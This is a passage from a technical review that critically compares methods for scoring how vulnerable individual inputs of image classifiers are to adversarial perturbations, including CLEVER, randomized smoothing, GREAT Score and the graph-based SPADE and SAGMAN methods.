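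Of the 32 adversarially trained models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, 30 had Kendall correlations of 0.68 to 0.85 between the margin and the estimated minimum. The other two had 0.28 and 0.43. A threshold that catches 95% of the inputs whose predictions an attack can change within 8/255 also flags 12% to 33% of the robust inputs on the 30 models, and about 83% on the other two.

Robust accuracy can't be used to identify the exceptions, since the model with a correlation of 0.43 had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models. An outsider would have to attack a sample of inputs to check whether the margin ranks them well. Ngnawé and colleagues raised the two low correlations to 0.57 and 0.62 by training a small network to predict the distance using the model's internal features, but an outsider can't see those features.

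These results also don't cover ordinary networks, on which almost every input is fragile at the usual perturbation budgets. Confidence is still a natural baseline on those networks, including for evaluating trained detectors of fragile inputs.

### CLEVER

The margin doesn't measure how fast the gap can close. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score that accounts for this rate and doesn't depend on any attack. CLEVER needs gradients, so it is a white-box method, but several black-box scores are modeled on it.

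Let c be the predicted class, j another class, and g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) the gap between their logits. Suppose that the gradient of g is no larger than L anywhere within distance R of x. A perturbation δ can then lower the gap by at most L‖δ‖, so class j can't overtake c until ‖δ‖ reaches g(x)/L. Taking the smallest such value over all other classes gives a lower bound on the minimum adversarial perturbation:

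min over j ≠ c of gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ, capped at R.

For L2 perturbations, the size of the gradient is its ordinary length. For L∞ perturbations, it is the sum of the absolute values of its components, as in the formula from *DeepFool*. That formula uses the gradient at x, so it estimates the distance. Using the largest gradient anywhere nearby gives a bound instead.

L is the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the gap can change near x. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes CLEVER as converting the estimation of robustness into the estimation of this constant. Finding it exactly would mean checking every point in the ball, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling:

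1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R = 5 around x, and compute the size of the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep only the largest.
3. Repeat for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and use its upper end, a, as the estimate of L.
5. Return g(x)/a, or R if that is smaller. To cover every wrong class, repeat for each and keep the lowest result.

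Step 4 is there because the largest sampled gradient will usually fall short of the true maximum. Extreme value theory describes the distribution of the largest of many independent draws. If that distribution, suitably rescaled, settles down as the number of draws grows, it must approach one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull because it has a finite upper end:

P(maximum ≤ y) = exp{−((a − y)/b)^s} for y < a,

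where b sets the spread and s the shape. If the batch maxima run up to 11.5 and the fitted upper end is 12, a gap of 6 gives a score of 0.5. A standard goodness-of-fit test accepted the fit for at least 93% of images in every setting.

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with randomly chosen target classes, CLEVER's L2 score averaged 0.30, and the attack's perturbations averaged 0.65. CLEVER estimates a lower bound, which should never exceed the size of a successful perturbation, but its L2 score did for up to 4% of images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3.

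Some averages in the same paper look worse. On a small CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the attack reached the runner-up class with an average L2 perturbation of 0.26, while the average CLEVER score was 0.60. Weng and colleagues plotted scores against attack results for individual images but didn't compute a rank correlation, so the paper doesn't show how well CLEVER ranks inputs.

Where the samples fall may be part of the problem. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface, so half of the points drawn uniformly from an L2 ball of radius 5 are within about 0.001 of it. CLEVER therefore measures gradients almost entirely at a distance of about 5 from the picture, but the attack needed to move only 0.26. CLEVER can miss a steep region that close to the picture.

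CLEVER is also slow. On the GPU that Weng and colleagues used, 500 batches take about 24 minutes per image and target class on MobileNet and 74 minutes on Inception-v3, though they found that 50 to 100 batches are usually enough. Because of these run times, it helps to select inputs before running CLEVER. SPADE, which compares distances between inputs with distances between outputs, can be used to select them.

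### Objections to CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that CLEVER, like many attacks, fails on models with masked gradients. Suppose a model rounds every pixel to one of eight levels before classifying the picture. Its output stays constant between steps, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. CLEVER then estimates that the gap can't close and returns its highest possible score, even though a small change that crosses a step may change the label.

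In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that an evaluator who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing gradients. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with random target classes. Rounding to eight levels lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.26, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.28, so hidden gradients no longer inflated the score.

That reply works only for someone with access to the model's internals. Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as a white-box tool and accept that gradients estimated from outputs would fail on a staircase function. The score is also still an estimate, as Goodfellow said. Weng and colleagues proposed a second version that uses curvature as well as slope. It raised the estimated bound for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was a random class.

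### Why random noise rarely finds the worst direction

Without gradients, one can add random noise to an input and measure how much the output changes, but in high dimensions this gives little information about the worst case.

Suppose a flat boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of the image's 3,072 values has a typical length of σ√3,072, or about 55σ, but its component perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of only σ. For that standard deviation to reach 0.5, the typical length of the noise must be about 27.7.

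| Typical length of the noise | Spread in the dangerous direction | Chance that a noisy copy crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1 in 67 million |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1 in 360 |
| 27.7 | 0.5 | 1 in 6 |

An attacker who knows the direction needs a perturbation of length 0.5, but random noise of that length will never cross the boundary in practice. Noise of length 27.7 crosses fairly often, but it is 16 times as long as a shift of 8/255 in every pixel value. It would also push about a third of mid-grey pixels outside the 0 to 1 range.

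### Replacing the gradients with outputs

The most literal black-box version of CLEVER would estimate each gradient by changing one input value at a time. CLEVER needs 512,000 gradients per image, and estimating each one on CIFAR-10 takes 3,073 queries, for a total of about 1.6 billion queries. Google's image service once accepted 1,800 requests a minute, and at that rate scoring one image would take about 20 months.

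Wood and Zhang published a much older method in 1996 that needs only the model's outputs. It samples pairs of points, divides the change in output by the distance between them, and fits an extreme value distribution to the largest slopes. Weng and colleagues tested it under the name SLOPE. For random target classes on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it gave an average L2 score of 2.50, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a perturbation of only 0.37. The noise calculation suggests that the score is too high because a line between two random points is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the slope along it is far below the maximum and the model looks much more robust than it is.

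Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, proposed a score based on how fast the whole set of class probabilities changes. For an input x, the Fisher information matrix is

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ ∇log pₖ (∇log pₖ)ᵀ.

A small perturbation δ changes the probabilities by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The largest eigenvalue of F(x), written λ, gives the rate of change in the worst direction, so an input with a high λ is fragile.

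In the black-box version, the evaluator picks a random direction u of length 1 and submits two copies of the input, moved a small step h forwards and backwards along it. Then

uᵀF(x)u ≈ Σₖ pₖ [(log pₖ(x + hu) − log pₖ(x − hu)) / 2h]².

The evaluator repeats this for many directions and keeps the largest value as the estimate of λ. This estimate has the same problem as SLOPE. If one direction dominates F(x), a random direction in 3,072 dimensions gives λ/3,072 on average, and the largest of 100 values is about λ/400. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that the chance of a random vector lining up with a fixed direction falls exponentially with the dimension. Their white-box version avoids this problem by using a much smaller matrix, with one row per class, but building that matrix requires gradients.

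In Zhang and colleagues' results, the average score for a ResNet-18 on medical images fell from 5.95 with gradients to 0.0056 without them. On CIFAR-100, another benchmark of small photographs, it fell from 0.73 to 0.0032. They describe the black-box scores as an order of magnitude lower, but the scores fell by factors of about 1,060 and 230. They also find it reassuring that both versions of the score put the two datasets in the same order, but this would happen by chance half the time. The difference between the two factors is more worrying for ranking, because if the reduction also varies from input to input, it can change their order.

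Even an exact λ can misrank inputs, because it shrinks as the model becomes confident. With two classes, λ = p(1 − p) times the squared length of the gap's gradient. Suppose one picture has a gap of 10 and a gradient of length 9, and another has a gap of 1 and a gradient of length 0.36. If the boundaries are flat, the first picture is 1.1 from its boundary and the second is 2.8 from its own. But λ is about 0.004 for the first and 0.025 for the second, so ranking by λ makes the more fragile picture look safer.

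The small step size is also a practical obstacle. Zhang and colleagues suggest a step of about 0.001. Spread over a CIFAR-10 picture, this changes a typical pixel value by 0.00002, about 200 times less than the 1/255 between neighbouring values in an 8-bit image. If a service accepts only ordinary image files, rounding would remove the change, so the service would receive the same picture both times and the estimated λ would be zero.

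### Randomized smoothing

We can estimate an input's distance to a decision boundary by adding noise to the input, without finding the nearest point on the boundary. If the boundary is flat and at distance r, the share of noisy copies that cross it depends only on r/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. We can therefore estimate r by counting the copies whose label changes.

Randomized smoothing turns this count into a guarantee, but for a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, gets the original classifier's label for each copy, and returns the most common one. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The certified radius, which Zhang and colleagues cite from work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019, is

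r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. No L2 perturbation shorter than that changes the smoothed classifier's label. The evaluator needs only labels from the original classifier, but has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

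The guarantee covers the majority vote over noisy copies, not the original classifier. Suppose the original classifier gives the wrong label in a thin spike that comes within 0.1 of the input. Noisy copies almost never land in the spike, so the certified radius could be 0.5 even though a perturbation of 0.1 fools the original. The radius is a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that fools a service only if the service answers by majority vote over noisy copies. For any other service, the radius is a fragility score without a guarantee, like the other scores.

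The radius can rank inputs only if the noise is large enough to change some labels. If 1,000 noisy copies of an input all keep its label, the evaluator can conclude with 99% confidence that p_A is at least 0.995, which gives a radius of 2.6σ, and every input that passes this test gets the same radius. To separate inputs about 0.5 from a flat boundary, σ must be at least 0.19, which makes the typical length of the noise more than 10. A network that was not trained on noise this large may give meaningless labels.

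### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, claim a guarantee for the original classifier from a single query per input. Their score for a picture x with true class y is

√(π/2) · max(p_y − max over k ≠ y of pₖ, 0).

Li and colleagues give each picture a score equal to 1.25 times the gap between the true class's probability and the highest other probability, or zero if the model misclassifies the picture. They average the score over pictures from a generative model and state that this average is a lower bound on the model's average minimum L2 perturbation. They also treat each picture's score as a lower bound on that picture's minimum perturbation.

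The proof doesn't support either claim. It relies on a smoothing lemma that if a function takes values between 0 and 1, its average over Gaussian noise added to its input can't change faster than a fixed rate. Li and colleagues average over the random numbers from which the generator makes a picture, then apply the rate to perturbations of the finished picture, which the lemma doesn't cover. At most, the lemma supports a bound for a classifier smoothed with noise added to the picture itself.

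The original classifier can't have such a guarantee. Multiplying a model's logits by 100 changes none of its labels, so every minimum adversarial perturbation stays the same. But almost every probability gap moves close to 1, and the score for correctly classified pictures rises to nearly 1.25, whereas HopSkipJump's median perturbation on a CIFAR-10 ResNet was only 0.13.

Li and colleagues checked 20 generated pictures on one adversarially trained network, and all 20 scores were below the perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. That is too few pictures, on too robust a network, to support the general claim.

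GREAT Score orders a model's correctly classified inputs by their probability gap and ties all misclassified ones at zero, so it gives no information beyond the confidence margin for ranking one model's inputs. Its purpose is to rank models. Across 17 CIFAR-10 models, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with that of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.90 after Li and colleagues tuned the output layer to match the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

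Both figures depend on a sigmoid output layer, which converts each logit separately into a number between 0 and 1. With a softmax alone, the best correlation Li and colleagues obtained was −0.50. Softmax probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them, so an outsider who receives only those probabilities can't compute the sigmoid values.

### Scores for comparing models

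LIME is a popular method for explaining predictions. It samples points around an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear function to them. The weights of that function approximate the gradient. Vora and Samala (2022), in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, add up the absolute weights for each input and average over a dataset:

brittleness = (1/nd) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁,

where n is the number of inputs, d the number of values in each, and wᵢ the weights for input i.

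Brittleness fell as robust accuracy rose on all three RobustBench datasets that Vora and Samala tested, but the differences were tiny. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.6028 for an ordinary network to 0.5956 for one with a robust accuracy of 67%, a drop of 1.2%. On ImageNet, the full range across networks was 0.04%, measured on 100 images. They give no error bars, so sampling noise could account for much of the smaller differences.

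Vora and Samala use the score only to rank models. One could rank inputs by ‖wᵢ‖₁, but this would measure how steep the output is and ignore how large a gap the attacker has to close. The weights are also poorly determined, because they are fit to 1,000 samples per input, too few for ordinary regression to determine 3,072 separate weights. The result then depends on how LIME groups the pixels or otherwise restricts the fit.

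In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) measure how many perturbations succeed, which distance does not capture. Their metric, adversarial sparsity, measures how hard it is to find a successful perturbation for a given input when the perturbation's direction is restricted. This is harder when fewer directions work.

Sparsity is defined for each input, so it can rank inputs by how rare successful perturbations are, but not by how small they can be. Olivier and Raj use it mainly to compare models and defences. It distinguishes defences that do nothing from those that help a little but still fail against strong attacks. They also found that data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its pictures, can increase sparsity without improving accuracy under attack. High sparsity offers limited reassurance against a capable attacker, who needs only one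 easily found direction that works.

### Combining distance with image frequency

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, rank inputs by two measurements together. The first is the distance to the decision boundary, which they estimate with PGD or DeepFool, both of which use gradients. The second is the flipping frequency, where "frequency" refers to the level of detail in the picture, not how often the prediction changes. They split the picture into frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine detail, and remove the finest bands one at a time until the prediction changes. If it changes early, the model depended on fine detail, which they treat as a sign of fragility.

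They rescale both measurements to run from 0 (most fragile) to 1, and call them D and F. The combined score is their harmonic mean,

T = 2DF / (D + F),

which is low if either measurement is low. For example, D = 0.9 and F = 0.1 give 0.18. The rescaling uses the smallest and largest values in the dataset, so adding one extreme picture can change the order of two others.

The frequency half of the score can be computed from labels alone, in about 32 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture. The distance from the original to the first filtered picture that changes the label is also an upper bound on the minimum adversarial perturbation. A black-box version of the whole score could use HopSkipJump to estimate its distances, but this would take many more queries.

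The case for adding frequency is weak, however. Nayak and colleagues argue that distance is not enough because inputs equally far from the boundary can take different numbers of attack steps, but the number of steps measures search effort, not fragility. Their main test measures what share of the inputs that a score flags as untrustworthy are misclassified. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with distances from PGD, the share was 23.5% for distance alone, 29.8% for frequency alone and 35.2% for the combination. The combination therefore finds wrong predictions better, but this doesn't show that it ranks inputs better by fragility.

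## Comparing distances between inputs with distances between outputs

An evaluator who has a set of inputs and the class scores the model returned for them can look for fragile inputs without querying the model again. If two inputs are close together but their outputs are far apart, the model's output must change quickly somewhere between them. *SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses this observation to compute a fragility score for each input and a robustness score for the whole model.

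SPADE measures both distances within graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture this part as a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. A straight line between two photographs can leave this surface and pass through images that don't look like anything. A path through a series of similar photographs stays closer to the surface.

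### Effective resistance and distortion

SPADE builds a graph in which each input is a node joined to its k nearest neighbours, the k inputs most similar to it. It then builds a second graph on the same nodes, joining each to the k nodes whose output vectors are most similar to its own.

The distance between two nodes in each graph is their effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance between them if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. Resistances along a path add up, and parallel paths lower the total, so two nodes are close if many short paths connect them. The shortest-path length depends on only one path, so a single stray edge could make two distant groups look close.

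The **distance mapping distortion** of two inputs p and q is the distance between them in the output graph divided by their distance in the input graph:

γ(p, q) = d_Y(p, q) / d_X(p, q).

Suppose four inputs form a cycle, 1-2-3-4-1, in the input graph and a path, 1-2-3-4, in the output graph. The model has separated inputs 4 and 1, which were neighbours. In the cycle, current between 4 and 1 can take the direct edge or the three-edge route through 2 and 3, so the resistance is (1 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.75. In the path, only the three-edge route remains, so the resistance is 3.

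| Pairs | Distance between inputs | Distance between outputs | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2, 2-3, 3-4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1-3, 2-4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-1 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |

### Turning distortions into a ranking

Ten thousand inputs form about 50 million pairs, so SPADE uses linear algebra to find the heavily distorted ones. The Laplacian of a graph is the matrix L = D − A, where A has a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and 0 elsewhere, and D is a diagonal matrix of each node's degree (its number of edges). If v assigns a number to every node, vᵀLv is the sum of (v_p − v_q)² over all edges (p, q). The effective resistance between nodes p and q is eᵀL⁺e, where e has 1 at p, −1 at q and 0 elsewhere, and L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L (L has no ordinary inverse).

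With these definitions, SPADE works as follows.

1. **Graphs.** Build the two nearest-neighbour graphs and compute their Laplacians, L_X for the inputs and L_Y for the outputs.
2. **Model score.** Find the largest eigenvalue of L_Y⁺L_X, written λmax. A high value means a fragile model.
3. **Embedding.** Take the r largest eigenvalues λ₁, …, λᵣ and their eigenvectors, and form the matrix V = [v₁√λ₁, …, vᵣ√λᵣ]. Each row gives one input's coordinates in a new space.
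4. **Edge scores.** For every edge of the input graph, compute the squared distance between the coordinates of its two ends, ‖Vᵀe‖².
5. **Node scores.** Average each input's edge scores over its neighbours in the input graph. A high average means a fragile input.

If both graphs are connected, λmax is also the largest value of vᵀL_Xv / vᵀL_Yv. Its eigenvector assigns numbers to the nodes that change little along edges of the output graph but change a lot along edges of the input graph. In the example, the eigenvector is (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5). The three edges that both graphs share each contribute 1, and the edge 4-1, which exists only in the input graph, contributes 3² = 9. The ratio is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4, which equals both λmax and the distortion of 4-1.

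With this eigenvector scaled to length 1, edge 4-1 scores 7.2 and the other three edges score 0.8 each. Each node's score is the average of its edges' scores, so nodes 1 and 4 score 4, while nodes 2 and 3 score 0.8. SPADE therefore ranks inputs 1 and 4 as the most fragile.

### What the theorems prove

Cheng and colleagues support the method with three theorems. All three use effective resistance in the two graphs as the distance, and the algebra requires the output graph to be connected.

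Theorem 1 shows that λmax is at least as large as the largest distortion of any pair. Both are maxima of the same ratio, but the largest distortion is taken only over vectors with a single 1 and a single −1, while λmax is taken over all vectors. λmax therefore bounds the model's Lipschitz constant "under the manifold setting". Over the sampled inputs, that constant equals the largest distortion. The theorem can't bound the model's behaviour between the samples, where an attack's perturbed input lies.

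Theorem 2 gives a lower bound for groups of inputs. If we split the nodes into two groups, some edges of each graph will cross the split. The number of crossing edges in the output graph, divided by the number in the input graph, is at least 1/λmax. In the example, two input edges but only one output edge cross between {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the ratio is 0.5, above the bound of 0.25.

Under Theorem 3, an edge's score is proportional to the cube of its distortion, assuming that the vector e for that edge lines up almost entirely with one of the dominant eigenvectors of L_X L_Y⁺. If e is exactly such an eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ, the distortion equals λ. The matching eigenvector in the embedding can be written v = L_Y⁺e, so vᵀe is the output resistance, which equals λ times the input resistance. The edge score λ(vᵀe)² is then λ³ times the square of the input resistance. Scores are therefore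 proportional to λ³ across edges if the edges have similar input resistances and the eigenvectors keep this scaling.

In the example, edge 4-1 satisfies the assumption exactly, but the other three edges don't. Their vectors mix the eigenvector for λ = 4 with eigenvectors for λ = 1, which the one-eigenvector embedding leaves out. The distortions 4 and 1.33 differ by a factor of 3, so under the cubic relation the edge scores should differ by a factor of 27, but they differ by a factor of 9.

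The edges are still in the right order, but the exact power can change the order of the nodes, because a node score is an average of edge scores. Suppose one input has two edges with distortions of 4 and 1, and another has two edges with distortions of 3. If edge scores grow with the cube of the distortion, the first input looks more fragile (32.5 against 27). If they grow with the square, the second input looks more fragile (9 against 8.5).

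None of the three theorems involves a label or a decision boundary. At best, SPADE estimates how quickly the output changes around an input. Converting that rate into a minimum adversarial perturbation also requires the gap between the top two class scores, which CLEVER uses but SPADE does not.

### Cost

SPADE needs one query per input, or none if the evaluator already has the outputs, whereas HopSkipJump needs thousands. But SPADE needs class scores, since labels alone would give only ten distinct output vectors on CIFAR-10.

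The computation is also fast. *SAGMAN* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a later method from the same group, uses approximate neighbour search, whose running time grows roughly as n log n for n inputs, and fast eigenvalue solvers, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of edges. Even exact resistances are practical to compute for a typical test set. Shen (2026), in *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes*, computed the eigenvectors of a network of 3,480 proteins in 1.91 seconds. The time for an exact calculation grows with the cube of n, so 10,000 images would take about 45 seconds and 50,000 about an hour and a half.

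### The published results

*SPADE* compares the model score across CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. The score fell from 432 to 79 as the budget rose. This is the expected direction, because a lower score indicates more robustness and networks trained against larger perturbations should be more robust.

Theorem 2 suggests another explanation for the drop, however. It implies that, for any split of the inputs into two groups, λmax is at least the number of input-graph edges between the groups divided by the number of output-graph edges between them. Suppose the input graph for a set of cat and dog pictures has 2,000 edges joining a cat to a dog, which is plausible because pictures with similar pixels often show different animals. If a classifier separates the classes so well that its output graph has only five such edges, λmax is at least 400. If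 a less decisive classifier leaves 25, the bound falls to 80. A model can therefore get a bad score for separating the classes well, as a classifier should.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) note in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images. The fall from 432 to 79 could therefore partly reflect classes that overlap more in the output. Comparing networks with equal accuracy and confidence but different robustness would help separate the two explanations.

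Cheng and colleagues also found that the edges SPADE ranked highest had larger distortions than random edges. This supports using the eigenvector shortcut to find pairs of inputs with large distortions, but it doesn't show that the inputs in those pairs are easy to attack.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to that question when they used SPADE to choose the inputs for CLEVER. If SPADE finds fragile inputs, its choices should have lower CLEVER scores than inputs picked at random. With ten-neighbour graphs, SPADE's top ten inputs scored lower than ten random ones on five of eight networks, and higher on the other three. If SPADE's ranking were unrelated to CLEVER, and either result were equally likely on each network, SPADE's choices would score lower on five or more networks 36% of the time.

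A further comparison in the appendix of *SPADE* is less favourable. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks it covers, the ten inputs that SPADE ranked most fragile had higher CLEVER scores than the ten it ranked least fragile. CLEVER scores can be wrong, so this doesn't prove that the ranking is backwards. But Cheng and colleagues chose CLEVER as their measure, and a good ranking should have passed this test easily.

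### Neighbouring images are far apart

Cheng and colleagues use a node's SPADE score to measure fragility, treating it as a stand-in for the size of the model's gradient near that input. This works if the model is about as steep between neighbouring images as it is right next to each one. The farther apart the neighbours are, the less likely that is.

Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table lists the smallest such distance in each dataset next to the usual perturbation budget. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

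| Images | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, got the same CIFAR-10 distance when they pooled the training and test images. This distance equals 54 steps of 1/255. It is the minimum over the whole dataset, so most images are farther than that from any image of another class.

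Actual attacks on ordinary networks need much less than the budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a white-box attack that searches for small perturbations. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it needed an average L∞ change of 0.006, or about 1.5/255. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes is 35 times that distance apart. On a network trained against L∞ attacks, the average change was 0.024, and the closest pair is still about nine times that distance apart.

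SPADE therefore compares outputs for images that are much farther apart than an original image and its adversarial version. Two images can have similar outputs even though a small change to either would fool the model. Images of the same class can be closer together than the distances in the table, and some are near-duplicates. But if the model gives two images the same label, comparing them provides no direct evidence of where the nearest decision boundary is.

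Yang and colleagues are more optimistic about the same distances. They prove that, because the classes are so far apart, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on these images, with outputs that change slowly around each one. Distances between images might be a reasonable guide to the local behaviour of such a classifier, but they are a poor guide for an ordinary network, whose outputs can change sharply when pixel brightness changes by only one or two steps.

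### What the graphs discard

SPADE's nearest-neighbour graphs are unweighted, so every edge has a resistance of one ohm, whether it joins two near-duplicates or two barely similar photographs. If all the distances between inputs grew tenfold, the graph and the scores would stay the same. One benefit is that multiplying all the logits by 100, which doesn't change the predictions, doesn't change a graph built from the logits either. But using unweighted edges also removes differences in scale between parts of the data, and those differences could help to show where the model is steep.

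If SPADE builds the output graph from probabilities, the nearest neighbours of images with a top-class probability above 0.99999 depend on differences of less than about 0.00001, yet the resulting edges count as much as any others. If the service rounds its probabilities, many of these images tie, and the graph then depends on how the software breaks ties.

The scores also depend on k. In the four-node example, each input has two neighbours in the cycle. With k = 3, every node is joined to every other in both graphs, so all distortions equal 1 and the four inputs tie. The scores also depend on which other inputs are in the collection. If we add a fifth input that is a neighbour of both 1 and 4 in both graphs, the distortion of 4-1 falls from 4 to 2.2, although the model, the original four inputs and their minimum adversarial perturbations are unchanged.

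Effective resistance has a further weakness in large graphs. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, proved that if a large graph is well connected, the resistance between nodes u and v approaches

1/d_u + 1/d_v,

where d_u and d_v are the nodes' degrees. Current leaving u has to pass through u's own edges, which act as d_u parallel resistors. Beyond them there are so many routes to v's edges that the rest of the trip adds almost nothing. In simulations, about 1,000 nodes were often enough for this to happen, and the effect was stronger for high-dimensional data.

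If both of SPADE's graphs behaved this way, distortions would carry little information about the model. With 20 edges at every node, two neighbours in the input graph would be about 0.1 apart. Their outputs would also be about 0.1 apart in the output graph, even if the model sent them to opposite ends of it, so the distortion would be about 1.

The proof requires the degrees to grow with the number of nodes, so it doesn't guarantee this for graphs with ten neighbours per node. But Shen found the same pattern in real networks that the proof doesn't cover. Across 24 protein networks with 591 to 3,480 nodes, the typical resistance was within about 4% of the formula, even though every network had nodes with only one edge. Shen also tested whether the part of resistance that degree doesn't explain could predict where a neural network makes errors. It accounted for only 0.37% of the variation left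 over after other predictors. This wasn't a test of SPADE, which compares resistances in two graphs.

The formula fails when a graph has a bottleneck, such as two large groups joined by a few edges. All the current between the groups has to pass through those edges, so the resistance stays high. A good classifier's output graph is likely to have such bottlenecks between classes. SPADE's large distortions may therefore come mainly from inputs with similar pixels that the model puts in different classes. Such an input may resemble pictures from another class, which is more a fact about the data than about how easily an attacker can change the prediction.

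If no edge joins the groups, the output graph is disconnected. *SPADE* reports that this happened with some robust models. The resistance between two disconnected nodes is infinite, but the pseudoinverse still gives a finite number. Suppose the model in the four-node example had split the outputs into two pairs, 1-2 and 3-4. The uncorrected formula gives a distance of 0.5 between the outputs of 4 and 1, and a distortion of 0.67. That is lower than the 1.33 for inputs 1 and 2, whose outputs are still neighbours. λmax also falls, from 4 to 2, so the model appears *more* robust after separating the groups completely. Adding weak edges between the groups would make the resistances meaningful again, but the scores would then depend on the weight of those edges.

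### Attacks that leave the data manifold

Distances between real images can reveal how a model behaves along the data manifold, but an attacker can leave the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) measured how far ordinary adversarial examples lie from the manifold and found that they leave it almost at a right angle. This held even when the manifold around each image was approximated from the image's 50 nearest neighbours, the same sort of information that SPADE's input graph contains. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximated the manifold with a neural network that compresses images, and found that adversarial perturbations were roughly perpendicular to the manifold on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

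Any method that relies on recorded outputs can miss fragility in directions along which real images don't vary. Suppose every real image lies on a flat surface, and let w be a direction perpendicular to it, so that w·x = 0 for every real image x. If we add a term c(x)(w·x) to one of the model's output scores, where c(x) can be any smooth function, the recorded outputs stay the same because the term is zero on every real image. SPADE's graphs and scores therefore stay the same too. But where c(x) is large, a tiny step along w changes the prediction, so by choosing c(x) we can make almost any input the most fragile one.

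Trained networks don't necessarily contain such a term, but training on real images does little to rule it out, because the term has no effect on them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies this situation for small networks whose training data lie on a flat surface, and considers only perturbations perpendicular to that surface. Real images don't lie exactly on a flat surface, but the paper shows that MNIST and CIFAR-10 images lose little information when projected onto one of much lower dimension.

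Models can also be fragile along the manifold, and SPADE might detect some of that fragility. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) built attacks that stay close to an approximate manifold and found that they succeeded more often than ordinary attacks that leave it. But the true manifold is unknown, as the paper acknowledges, so what counts as staying on it depends on the approximation. And since an attacker can move in any direction, a score for fragility along the manifold would rank inputs correctly only if fragility in the other directions followed the same order.

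### Changes for graph neural networks

The same group later adapted the method to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of an existing graph, such as papers in a citation network. An attacker can change a node's features, add edges, or remove them. In *SAGMAN*, Cheng and colleagues write that distortions are meaningful only if both inputs and outputs lie near low-dimensional manifolds, which raw graph data may not do. They made two main changes.

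The first is a reduction in dimension. SAGMAN describes each node by its features and its position in a few dozen eigenvectors of the original graph's Laplacian. On Cora, a citation network with 2,485 papers, resistances computed from 50 eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.82 with the exact values across 100 random pairs of nodes. With 500 eigenvectors, the correlation was 0.99.

SAGMAN also replaces the plain nearest-neighbour graph with a weighted one. Each edge's weight is one over the squared distance between its ends, which restores the information about scale that SPADE discards. SAGMAN then removes the edges that contribute least to the graph's resistances. The remaining steps, from computing distortions to scoring nodes, follow SPADE.

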